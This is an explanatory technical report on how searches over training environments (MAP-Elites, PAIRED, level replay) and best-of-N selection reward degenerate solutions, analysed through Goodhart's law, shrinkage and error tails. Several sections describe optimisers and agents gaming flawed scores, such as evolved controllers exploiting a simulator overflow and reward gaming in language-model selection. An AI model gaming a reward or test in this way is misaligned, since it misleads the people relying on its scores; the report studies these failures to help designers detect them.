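# Degenerate high-scoring solutions in automated search over environments, and how to tell them from real diversity

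## How a search over environments works, and what makes a result degenerate

In machine learning, an environment is a world or task in which an agent acts, together with its rules and scoring. Examples include a maze with an exit, a driving simulator, and a mock office suite in which a language model has to pay the right invoices. Researchers use environments to train agents and to find out what they can do. Building environments by hand is slow and misses cases. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a warehouse robot that picks objects out of a bin, where the developers may not know in advance how the objects will lie.

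Programs now search for environments by proposing many candidates, letting agents try them, scoring each one and keeping the best. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies this method to rough ground for walking robots, and *DéjàQ* (2026) applies it to questions used to train a language model. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes mazes and traffic scenes as Python code, and the search keeps whichever candidate the current agents handle worst.

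A search like this needs a number to maximise, but its designers usually want something that has no ready-made measure, such as mazes that teach planning or traffic that a real car will meet. The property they want is the target, and the measurable score that the program maximises in its place is the proxy fitness. The two usually agree well enough for the search to be useful, but some winners are degenerate solutions, which score high on the proxy fitness but do poorly on the target.

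### The parts of the search

Every search over environments starts with what Dennis and colleagues call an underspecified environment, a world with free parameters that have not yet been set. In their navigation example, these parameters are the positions of the obstacles. The set of all possible settings is Θ, and choosing one setting θ from Θ gives a level, a concrete task that an agent can attempt. When the parameters are wall positions, Θ is large, but every level is a maze. Searching over code allows much more variety, because a new program can change the rules as well as the layout.

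The generator produces new settings. The simplest generators draw them at random, but Dennis and colleagues point out that this seldom produces anything like a wall in a maze. Most generators instead modify levels that the search already has. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) edit maze layouts directly. For levels of the video game Mario, they vary the numeric inputs to a neural network that draws the levels.

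Agents then try the candidate. Bhatt and colleagues use a single agent that no longer learns, and average its results over 50 runs per maze because the runs are partly random. Sygkounas and colleagues let agents and levels improve together, and judge each new level against a weighted mixture of all the agents so far.

The program uses these attempts to compute the proxy fitness and a descriptor, which is a short list of measured features that describe the level. For a maze, these might be the number of walls, which the program can count from the layout, and the length of the agent's path, which it can measure only by running the agent. The program then stores each result in an archive, in a place determined by its descriptor.

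The example from here on is a search for hard mazes. Each maze is a 16 by 16 grid with one start square and one goal square, and any other square may hold a wall. The agent moves up, down, left or right and has a limited number of steps. The proxy fitness is the agent's failure rate over 20 attempts at each maze. The search is meant to find mazes that this agent cannot yet solve but a better one could.

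If walls block every side of the goal, the agent fails all 20 attempts and the maze scores 1.0, the highest possible score. Four walls are enough anywhere on the grid, and two are enough if the goal is in a corner. A maze that is hard in the intended sense can at best tie this score, and will often score lower because a weak agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance.

When Dennis and colleagues set a generator to minimise the agent's reward, it produced mazes with unreachable goals. To fix this, they had the generator maximise regret instead, which is the gap between the best return achievable on a level and the return the agent gets. Sygkounas and colleagues report that language models can also write infeasible environments when unconstrained, and they confine their model to helper functions that guarantee a solvable level.

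### MAP-Elites, step by step

An ordinary optimiser returns one best result, but a training set or test suite needs many good results that differ from each other. Quality-diversity algorithms supply them. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best known of these algorithms, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), for problems such as robot design. The user picks the features that should vary and divides each into bands, which creates a grid of cells. The algorithm looks for the best result in every cell, and the highest-scoring one found so far is that cell's elite.

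For the mazes, the two features are the number of walls (0 to 254) and the distance from start to goal, counted in rows plus columns (1 to 30). Dividing each feature's range into ten bands gives 100 cells. The search then runs as follows.

1. Begin with an empty archive and generate a batch of random mazes. Run the agent on each, record its failure rate and descriptor, and place the maze in the matching cell. If two mazes land in the same cell, keep the one with the higher failure rate.
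2. Choose a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Alter the copy at random: add or remove a wall, move the start or the goal. Some versions also combine parts of two elites.
4. Run the agent on the altered maze and compute its failure rate and descriptor.
5. Look up the cell. If it is empty, store the maze there. If it is occupied, the new maze takes the place only if its failure rate is strictly higher; the loser is gone for good.
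6. Go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out, or until the archive meets some condition, such as a given share of filled cells.

Because a sealed maze has a failure rate of 1.0 and nothing can score strictly higher, step 5 never removes it from its cell. Step 2 then makes it a parent. If the alteration adds or removes a wall on one random square, it touches a four-wall seal less than 2% of the time (4 squares out of 254), so the offspring are nearly always sealed too. Offspring with more or fewer walls, or with the start in a new place, can fall into neighbouring cells and become the elites there. A seal fits at any distance between start and goal unless the two are adjacent, so all 100 cells can end up with a sealed maze as their elite.

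Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, judge the outcome of such a search by two things, how good the stored results are and how much of the feature space they cover. The usual metrics follow from that. With M cells in the grid, Bhatt and colleagues define them like this:

- coverage = (number of filled cells) / M
- QD-score = the sum of the fitnesses of all elites, with an empty cell counting as 0

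Suppose one run fills 60 of the 100 cells with sound mazes whose average failure rate is 0.5. Its coverage is 60% and its QD-score is 30. Another run fills every cell with a sealed maze, so its coverage is 100% and its QD-score is 100. The second archive has the highest possible score on both metrics, but none of its mazes are usable for training.

Definitions vary between papers, so readers should check them before comparing figures. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) and *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) use the plain sum of fitness and the fraction of cells filled. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines coverage as the number of filled cells and rescales each fitness by the lowest and highest values in the archive before summing. On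 the archive of sealed mazes, that formula divides zero by zero because every maze has the same fitness.

Low coverage is not necessarily a fault. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no solution with those features exists or because the search did not find one. They describe the members of a full grid as diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space", but wall count and distance do not measure whether the goal is reachable.

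### Five kinds of degenerate solution

Proxy fitness and the target are seldom measured on the same scale, so the gap between them can't simply be found by subtraction. A solution is degenerate when it scores near the top on proxy fitness and near the bottom on the target, and someone has to decide where "near the bottom" begins. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms what designers tend to want. The survey groups quality checks under correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity (how closely the environment resembles the real thing), and says tasks should be neither too simple nor systematically impossible. It also finds that methods for checking correctness are much more developed than methods for the other three.

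It helps to sort degenerate solutions by where the undeserved score comes from.

- Impossible: nothing an agent could do would complete the task. The sealed maze belongs here, and so does an office task that needs a record missing from the database.
- Trivial: the level asks nothing of the agent. Failure rate as the fitness keeps such levels out, but other choices let them in. Bhatt and colleagues score a maze 1 if it is solvable and 0 if it is not. Sealed mazes then get nothing, while an empty room scores exactly as much as a labyrinth, and only the descriptor pushes the search towards anything more demanding.
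- Exploitative: the score comes through a flaw in the scoring or the simulation. Say that a certain arrangement of walls crashes the maze program, and that the software logs every crash as a failed attempt. The maze may be perfectly easy.
- Lucky: the score is a fluke of the sample. Take mazes that the agent really fails half the time. With 20 attempts each, about 58 in every 1,000 will show a failure rate of 0.70 or more, and those are the ones the search keeps. Evaluating every stored result again several times and rebuilding from the new scores gives a corrected archive.
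- Duplicate: many entries are the same thing over again. Here the fault lies in the collection, and a single entry may be fine taken alone. A hundred copies of one good corridor, each with different irrelevant walls elsewhere, would still give full coverage.

An entry can belong to more than one kind. Each of the hundred sealed mazes is impossible, and they are also duplicates of one another. It can also be hard to tell whether an entry is impossible or exploitative when the checker, the program or model that decides whether the agent did the task, requires something the task never mentioned. The agent can then pass only by guessing, even though the task as stated may be doable. It seems best to call that case exploitative, because only the checker needs to be fixed.

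The best recent figures on how common this is outside toy mazes come from *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which language-model agents assembled simulated business tasks. Each of the 4,662 tasks in one round had already passed an entry test, in which the checker had to reject the untouched starting state and accept a reference solution. A capable model then tried every task eight times and never succeeded on 1,324 of them, or 28%. In 52% of those, the checker required something that neither the request nor the business rules specified. In another 23%, a record, column or tool in the simulated world was missing or inconsistent. Only the remaining 25% were sound tasks that the model could not do.

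A search that ranked these tasks by failure rate would tie all 1,324 for first place, but only about 330 would be the kind its designers wanted. An AI agent made the diagnoses, so its errors affect the percentages. Jiang and colleagues were also not selecting tasks for failure. A search that did would probably collect a larger share of broken tasks, though we cannot tell from their data how much larger.

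### Surprise is a poor test

The history of the field suggests that a strange solution is not always degenerate. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures for stories of unexpected results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Many involve a fitness function that went wrong, which they connect with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. But one of the collection's four groups consists of legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters had expected.

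In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long run, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator, and he was right. The evolved controllers produced forces that would have killed a real pilot. The computer could not store numbers that large, so they rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on aircraft or pilot. These controllers are exploitative solutions in the sense defined above.

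Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the right one of several input signals. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to do this, so the experimenters suspected an exploit, as Feldt had. They ran a solution on every possible case, expecting to find an error in the fitness calculation, but it passed them all. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them. This exhaustive test distinguished Hodjat's result from Feldt's when the scores could not, but few environments are small enough to test this way.

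The third case comes from MAP-Elites itself. Antoine Cully and his team wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits so that it could keep walking after damage. Their descriptor was the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and they assumed that the cell with zero contact for all six feet was impossible to fill. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a discovery, and it surely is one for a robot that may lose the use of its feet. According to a caption in their article, however, the simulation ignores the first few tenths of a second so that the robot's initial position does not count. This omission is harmless if the goal is steady walking without feet, but the gait fails if the robot must never put a foot down from the moment it is switched on.

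DeepMind (2020) places desirable novelty and reward gaming on one spectrum and concludes that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Move 37, which its Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, startled human experts and turned out to be pivotal, but an agent that satisfies a badly written reward can look just as inventive.

That conclusion seems right when nobody has stated the target, but too pessimistic once somebody has. Hodjat's team could settle their question because they could check whether the solution forwarded the correct signal in every case. If they had also wanted the rules to run on an engine with a different evaluation order, the compact solution might well have failed. For the mazes, a usable target would require that some path connects start and goal within the step limit, that a stronger agent succeeds in most attempts, and that no two entries defeat the weak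 agent in the same way. The sealed maze is degenerate under that target, but it is a good test level for a designer who wants to know whether an agent can recognise an impossible task and stop.

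## Why selecting on a proxy favours its errors

A maze can have a high failure rate because it is hard, or because failure rate is a poor measure of its difficulty. The search selects on failure rate alone, so it keeps both kinds. The more mazes it tries, the more likely it is to find one whose difficulty is measured very badly by failure rate.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is the original form of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper's examples include wind speeds and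 school tests, and the maze examples below are this report's own illustrations.

Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect proxy. Choosing the highest scores selects for the target and for anything else that raises the score. A maze's failure rate over 20 attempts depends partly on luck. Even a million attempts would leave some error, because this particular agent may be bad at left turns, which would make mazes full of them look harder than they would be for other agents.

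Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy works in the ordinary range but breaks down at the highest scores. Among random mazes with few walls, a failure rate of 0.6 probably indicates that a maze requires more planning than one with a failure rate of 0.3, but at 1.0 there are mazes with no path to the goal. Good average accuracy gives little warning of this, because optimisation leads to the small region where the proxy is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts the outcome of every possible treatment with a small average error, yet the treatment it ranks first has a predicted outcome close to the best achievable and an actual outcome of zero.

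Causal Goodhart requires someone to act directly on the measured quantity. Suppose designers notice that random mazes with long routes also demand more planning, because scattered walls produce both detours and dead ends. They write a generator that lengthens the route. The easiest way to do this is to fold a single corridor back and forth, which on a 16 by 16 grid can give a route of 134 moves with no junctions, leaving the agent nothing to plan. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary search as selection, which does not produce this effect on its own, though a hand-written operator that stretches corridors could.

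In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy. Dennis and colleagues' generator, which learned to make goals unreachable, fits here if a trained generator counts as an agent. Manheim and Garrabrant call the incentive version a cobra effect, after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that any sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some elements that carry out adversarial strategies. A space of programs may be rich enough for this, though a grid of walls is surely too simple.

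Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, the regressional mechanism tends to appear first, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial ones. This order is only a rule of thumb, and in the maze search the extremal failure can appear in the first random batch. All four mechanisms concern the score of a single entry, so duplicates need a separate explanation.

### Target plus error

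The simplest model of a proxy is

M = G + e

where M is the proxy fitness, G is the target on the same scale, and e is the error. Suppose that G and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_G² and σ_e². For a candidate that scored m, the probability density of its target at the value g is proportional to

exp(−g² / 2σ_G²) × exp(−(m − g)² / 2σ_e²)

The first factor reflects how common such a target is, and the second how common the error is that would make up the rest of the score. Their product is again a normal curve in g, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives g/σ_G² = (m − g)/σ_e², and therefore

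E[G | M = m] = m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

The fraction on the right is the shrinkage factor. If target and error have equal variances, it is one half, so on average half of any score is target and half is error.

If both variances are 1, suppose a search picks the candidate with the highest M out of 1,000 independent candidates. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. M has a variance of 2 and so a standard deviation of about 1.41, which means the winner averages about 4.6 on M and 2.3 on G. Its score on M is therefore about twice its value on G. A random candidate averages zero on G, and selecting on G itself would have yielded 3.24, so selecting on M still achieves 71% of the improvement possible with a perfect proxy. With 10,000 candidates, the winner averages 5.4 on M and 2.7 on G, so a larger search still improves G.

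Demski and Garrabrant point out that multiplying every score by the shrinkage factor removes the predictable disappointment. It does not change which candidate wins here, because the factor is the same for all of them.

The formula also extends to errors that depend on the target, as long as the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that with a covariance c between target and error, the factor for very high scores becomes

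(σ_G² + c) / (σ_G² + σ_e² + 2c)

They assume that the target varies more than the error, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption, the factor can be negative. With variances of 1 for the target and 4 for the error and a covariance of −1.5, the factor is −1/4, so each additional point on the proxy means a quarter of a point less on the target. But proxy and target are then negatively correlated across all candidates, so a modest random sample would reveal the problem before the search began.

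### One exploit in a thousand

A rare exploit gives no such warning. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit and otherwise follows the normal model with equal variances. An exploit scores 10 on M, higher than any ordinary candidate will reach, but its G is 0, no better than a random candidate's on average. The chance that N independent candidates include at least one exploit, and that an exploit therefore wins, is 1 − 0.999^N.

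| Candidates | Winner's average G if no exploits exist | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Winner's average G with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 9.5% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The best number of candidates lies between 100 and 200. Beyond that, adding candidates lowers the winner's average score on the target, while its average score on the proxy keeps rising towards 10.

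One in a thousand is a realistic figure for the mazes. If each square has an 18% chance of being a wall, the chance that all four squares next to an interior goal are walls is 0.18⁴, or about 0.00105.

A designer who tests the proxy on random candidates will hardly notice the exploits. In this example, the exploits lower the overall correlation between M and G only from 0.71 to 0.69. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this result for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model, a network trained to score answers, picks one. If two cases differ only among the top fraction δ of scores, the average quality of the winner can differ between them by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the full range of the target. The table uses this formula with δ = 0.001. A flaw in the top thousandth is therefore nearly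 undetectable until the search has tried about 1,000 candidates, so a pilot run of 100 that shows no exploits is weak evidence about a run of 10,000.

Exploits need not outscore everything to take over. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, the correct answers have the higher mean, and the incorrect ones have the wider spread. With few candidates the higher mean usually decides the contest. With many, the wider spread does, and the two maxima meet at roughly

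n* = exp(d² / 2s²)

where d is the gap between the means and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With d = 1 and s = 0.3, the crossover comes at about 260 candidates. With s = 0.25 it comes at about 3,000. A difference of 0.05 in the spread, which few pilot runs could measure, moves the danger point more than tenfold. The formula is an approximation, and it marks where the two maxima meet, which need not be the best place to stop.

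Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and conclude that its optimisation needs a principled limit. The breaking point seems equally hard to locate in advance for environments, but a limit is less pressing there because designers can often check the current winners against the target during the search. For mazes, a path-finding program does most of this checking. Where checking takes a lot of time or compute, the same reasoning favours stopping early or using a quantiliser, which picks at random among the top few percent of candidates.

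### What the tail of the error decides

More search always helped in the normal model but eventually hurt in the model with rare exploits, because the two differ in how quickly large errors become rare. The tail of a distribution is the probability of exceeding x as x grows. A normal tail shrinks faster than any exponential. A power-law tail such as 1/x³ shrinks by a factor of only eight each time x doubles, however large x is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy tail as one that shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

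Suppose a candidate scores 20 in a model where the target and the error each have a standard deviation of 1. If both are normal, a target of 10 with an error of 10 is far more probable than an ordinary target with an error of 20 (the densities are in proportion to e^−100 and e^−200), so the high score is evidence of a high target. If the error instead follows a power law, a single huge error is not so improbable, and the most likely explanation is an ordinary target with a huge error. Raising the score threshold further then selects almost entirely for error.

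El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove theorems about this. They keep only the top fraction α of candidates by proxy score. Within that group, they track the average target value and the correlation between proxy and target as α shrinks. The table lists their results alongside those of the other papers.

| Assumptions | What more search does to the target | Shown by |
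|---|---|---|
| Normal target and normal error, independent | Keeps raising it, ever more slowly | El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Kwa and colleagues |
| Target between 0 and 1, independent exponential error | Raises it to a plateau | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Target between 0 and 1, independent power-law error | Raises it, then returns it to the average of a random candidate | El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Gui and colleagues |
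| Independent power laws, with the heavier tail on the target | Keeps raising it, and the proxy becomes more reliable | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Errors that are wildest where the target is worst | Can push it below the average of a random candidate | El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Majka and El-Mhamdi; Gui and colleagues |

In the first case, more search uses more compute but does no harm. The target keeps rising even as the correlation within the selected group falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. In the second case, more search eventually stops helping. An exponential tail has the same shape above any cutoff, so once the threshold is high enough, raising it further doesn't change the distribution of targets.

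The third case is harmful compared with stopping earlier, though not compared with no search at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why the correlation turns negative. Under a power law, candidates that need a larger error to pass the threshold exceed it by more, on average, when they do pass. Suppose the density of the error falls as 1/x⁴ and the threshold is 2. Candidates with a target value of 1 need an error of at least 1, and those that pass average 2.5 on the proxy. Candidates with a target value of 0 need an error of at least 2, and those that pass average 3, so the worse candidates in the selected group have higher proxy scores on average.

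Kwa and colleagues prove a related result, which they call catastrophic Goodhart, for targets without an upper limit. If the error is independent of the target and has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target value of the selected candidates approaches the average of all candidates as the selection threshold rises. They also prove that, for such targets, the average grows without bound if the error is independent and its tail is lighter than every exponential.

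El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when the proxy and the target are negatively correlated among the selected candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word only when the target falls to its minimum. The power-law case in the third row is strong by the first definition but only weak by the second.

The theorems describe the limit of ever stronger selection, and the effects they predict may appear only when selection is extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and target. At a correlation of 0.99, the rule allows nothing more selective than the top 14%. Picking the best of 1,000 would need a correlation of about 0.9999995, which no proxy for a good maze will have. But in one of their examples, where target and error both follow power laws, the harm begins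 only at about the top one in 4 million, while the rule sets the limit at one in 256. The rule is useful as a warning, but its estimate of where harm begins can be off by several orders of magnitude.

Evidence from real scoring systems suggests that heavy-tailed errors are not usually why optimising a proxy fails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and the scores that one of them gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimising hard against small reward models makes answers worse, which should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. They also give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the target, but varies only where the target is mediocre. In that case, the selected candidates stay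 mediocre however high the score threshold is.

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures across 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with up to 32 answers per question. Wrong answers outweighed right ones among the top eighth of scores in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. In three of those six, any selection lowered correctness, and the worst lost 17 percentage points at 32 answers. Failures were uncommon at this scale, but environment searches usually consider far more than 32 candidates.

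### How far the theorems fit a search over environments

Most of the theorems assume that the error can be arbitrarily large and is independent of the target. Both assumptions fail here because the failure rate M cannot exceed 1. If the target G is also measured from 0 to 1, the error is at most 1 − G, so only mazes with the lowest G can have the largest errors. Among mazes that score exactly 1.0, the error equals 1 − G and is perfectly negatively correlated with the target. The error therefore cannot be independent of the target at the top of the scale, where the search selects its mazes.

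The last row of the table is therefore the relevant one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the target falls without limit because the error has a heavier tail where the target is worse, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the largest errors occur where the target is lowest, and the target falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so light tails don't protect against this kind of dependence. Gui and colleagues show that even with normally distributed errors, the selected candidate can be worse than a random pick if the error variance is greatest at low targets. They reproduced this in a simulation where the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 83%.

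These results show that dependent errors can make search harmful, but they don't establish whether a given simulator's errors will. Maze scores are capped at 1.0, so the outcome of the search depends on what share of the mazes scoring 1.0 are sound. Suppose one random maze in 1,000 is sealed, and one in 10,000 is sound but still defeats the agent in all 20 attempts. Then 91% of the mazes scoring 1.0 are sealed, and drawing more random mazes does not reduce that share.

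Simulators add further errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang scored 100,000 versions of a content recommendation system in a simulation with one wrong setting, which made the simulated user less prone to addiction than the real one. Measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The best available true score was 56,539. This is a toy model, but a driving or walking simulator with one wrong friction constant has much the same problem.

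An archive also differs from best-of-N because it keeps many winners. If 10,000 independent candidates are spread evenly over 100 cells, each cell receives 100. By the rare-exploit calculation, each cell then has a 9.5% chance of ending up with an exploit, so about nine or ten of the 100 elites would be exploits. A single winner chosen from all 10,000 would almost certainly be one. Dividing the candidates among cells happens to give some protection, because it weakens the selection within each cell.

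That protection depends on independent draws, which MAP-Elites makes only in its first batch. Once one elite in 100 is sealed, about 1% of new mazes inherit its seal, which is ten times the rate among random mazes. This share rises as the seal spreads to other cells. The formula 1 − 0.999^N can at best estimate when the first exploit arrives.

Assuming independent draws may also mispredict how soon exploits appear. A goal with walls on three sides has a single entrance, so a weak agent probably fails more often there. The search then keeps that layout and needs only one more wall to seal off the goal. Exploits that raise the score a little at each step will appear sooner than independent draws would suggest. An exploit that needs several changes together before the score rises at all may appear much later or never.

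*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports the closest measurements on related candidates. In its experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang adapted the shrinkage formula to sibling rewrites and used it to predict what fraction of the winner's lead over its siblings would remain on other questions. Across nine settings, the predicted fraction differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average. The prediction was too high where the true effects of the rewrites had heavy tails.

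Shrinkage therefore seems to work reasonably well for related candidates if their errors come from a limited sample of questions. But an error that all siblings share, such as an inherited seal, raises or lowers all their scores together, so it doesn't affect which of them wins.

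## When difficulty is the fitness: impossible levels, easy levels and coin flips

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) usually want levels at the edge of an agent's ability. They call the automatic production of such levels unsupervised environment design. Since 2020 they have tried a series of fitness functions for difficulty, and each has given high scores to its own kind of degenerate level.

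The simplest choice is to search for levels where the agent's return is lowest. In a grid of walls, this produces the sealed maze. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where an adversary applied forces to the joints. They raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength the adversary could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of the run whatever it did, which left it nothing to learn from.

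### Regret between two agents

Regret avoids this, because on an impossible level even the best agent gets nothing and the gap is zero. But computing it exactly requires the best possible return on every level, which nobody has for most tasks. Dennis and colleagues substitute a second learner. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks together: a protagonist, which is the agent the designers care about, an antagonist, which attempts the same levels, and an adversary, which builds them. For a level θ, with U standing for return,

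regret(θ) ≈ U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

In the maze experiments, training repeats these steps:

1. The adversary places the start, then the goal, then the walls one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the finished maze several times.
3. The program takes the antagonist's best return and subtracts the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to make this difference larger, and the protagonist to make it smaller.

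A sealed maze now scores zero, and so does a maze that both agents always solve. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist earns more on easier levels, so the highest-scoring level is the easiest one that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Dennis and colleagues expect this to produce a curriculum that gets harder as the protagonist improves. They also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, with the adversary and antagonist jointly responding as well as they can, no policy has a smaller worst-case regret than the protagonist's. If one policy can succeed on every solvable level, and success earns clearly more reward than failure, a protagonist that minimizes worst-case regret will also succeed on all of them.

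In the first results, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% of attempts at a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, compared with 10% for agents trained on return-minimising levels and 0% for agents trained on random ones. On a harder maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

But the proof does not cover training that never reaches equilibrium. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran PAIRED on CarRacing, a driving game in which 12 control points define the track. Early on, the adversary found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, while the antagonist continued to do well. After 5 million steps the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks, although the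 antagonist had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

The fitness was arguably right throughout, since a competent driver would have done much better than this protagonist on a round track. The tracks were degenerate because the designers wanted the protagonist to learn to drive from them, and it had stopped learning anything. The preference for the easiest level that the protagonist fails probably made the drift worse.

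Mediratta and colleagues stopped the drift by adding an entropy bonus, a reward that keeps a network's choices varied. When they also had each agent imitate the other, the protagonist beat the best earlier results on tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits. They found a related fault in mazes, where the adversary settled too early on a narrow set of designs and its mazes became sparse. When the adversary had 25 walls to place, agents trained with plain PAIRED succeeded in 24% of their attempts at the test mazes. The entropy bonus raised this to 45%, and adding imitation of the antagonist raised it to 59%. Imitation without the bonus lowered it to 18%.

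These repairs improve the training but don't change how regret is estimated. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out a weakness in that estimate. In some of their mazes, a locked door blocks the only route to the goal, and the agent has to fetch a key first. Such a maze scores well under PAIRED only if the antagonist can already use keys, but the antagonist has trained on the same levels as the protagonist. If neither has learned to use keys, the maze scores zero, just as a sealed maze does. PAIRED's protagonists did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

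### Estimating regret from one agent

Many later methods do without the antagonist. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) draws random levels, scores them, keeps the best in a buffer and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also mutates levels already in the buffer, much as MAP-Elites alters its elites. Both need a score that one agent's attempts can supply. They get it with the help of the agent's value function V, a learned prediction of the return still to come. The two usual scores are positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC). For an attempt of T steps,

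PVL = (1/T) × Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) )

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and R_max is the highest return it has had on the level. The prediction error at step k is δₖ = Rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ), where Rₖ is the reward at that step and γ discounts later rewards. The constant λ controls how much weight later errors carry. PVL therefore measures how much better things went than the agent predicted, while MaxMC measures how far the agent's predictions fall short of its highest return.

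Whether these scores track regret depends on V. For example, an agent might succeed with probability p in a maze that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting (γ = λ = 1). If V is accurate and stays at p until the end of each attempt, MaxMC equals the true regret, 1 − p, once the agent has succeeded at least once. PVL averages p(1 − p), because a success beats the prediction by 1 − p and a failure counts as zero.

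If the agent sees so little of its surroundings that V stays at 0.7 in every maze, MaxMC is 0.3 for every maze the agent has ever solved and −0.7 for the rest. PVL averages 0.3p, so a mastered maze now has the highest PVL and ties for the highest MaxMC.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested how the scores behave in practice using JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that navigates by laser range readings. They ran their best PLR-trained agent on random levels and selected 2,500, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. The even spread matters because most random levels are either mastered or hopeless, so a plain sample would contain few in between. They then ran ten copies of the agent in parallel on each level for 512 steps, and compared PVL and MaxMC with the success rate, p, and with learnability, p(1 − p).

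MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate and not at all with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it ranked mastered levels alongside learnable ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, because an agent that sees little of the map predicts its return badly.

A slight correlation is thin evidence that training goes wrong. The levels that each method stored during training are more telling.

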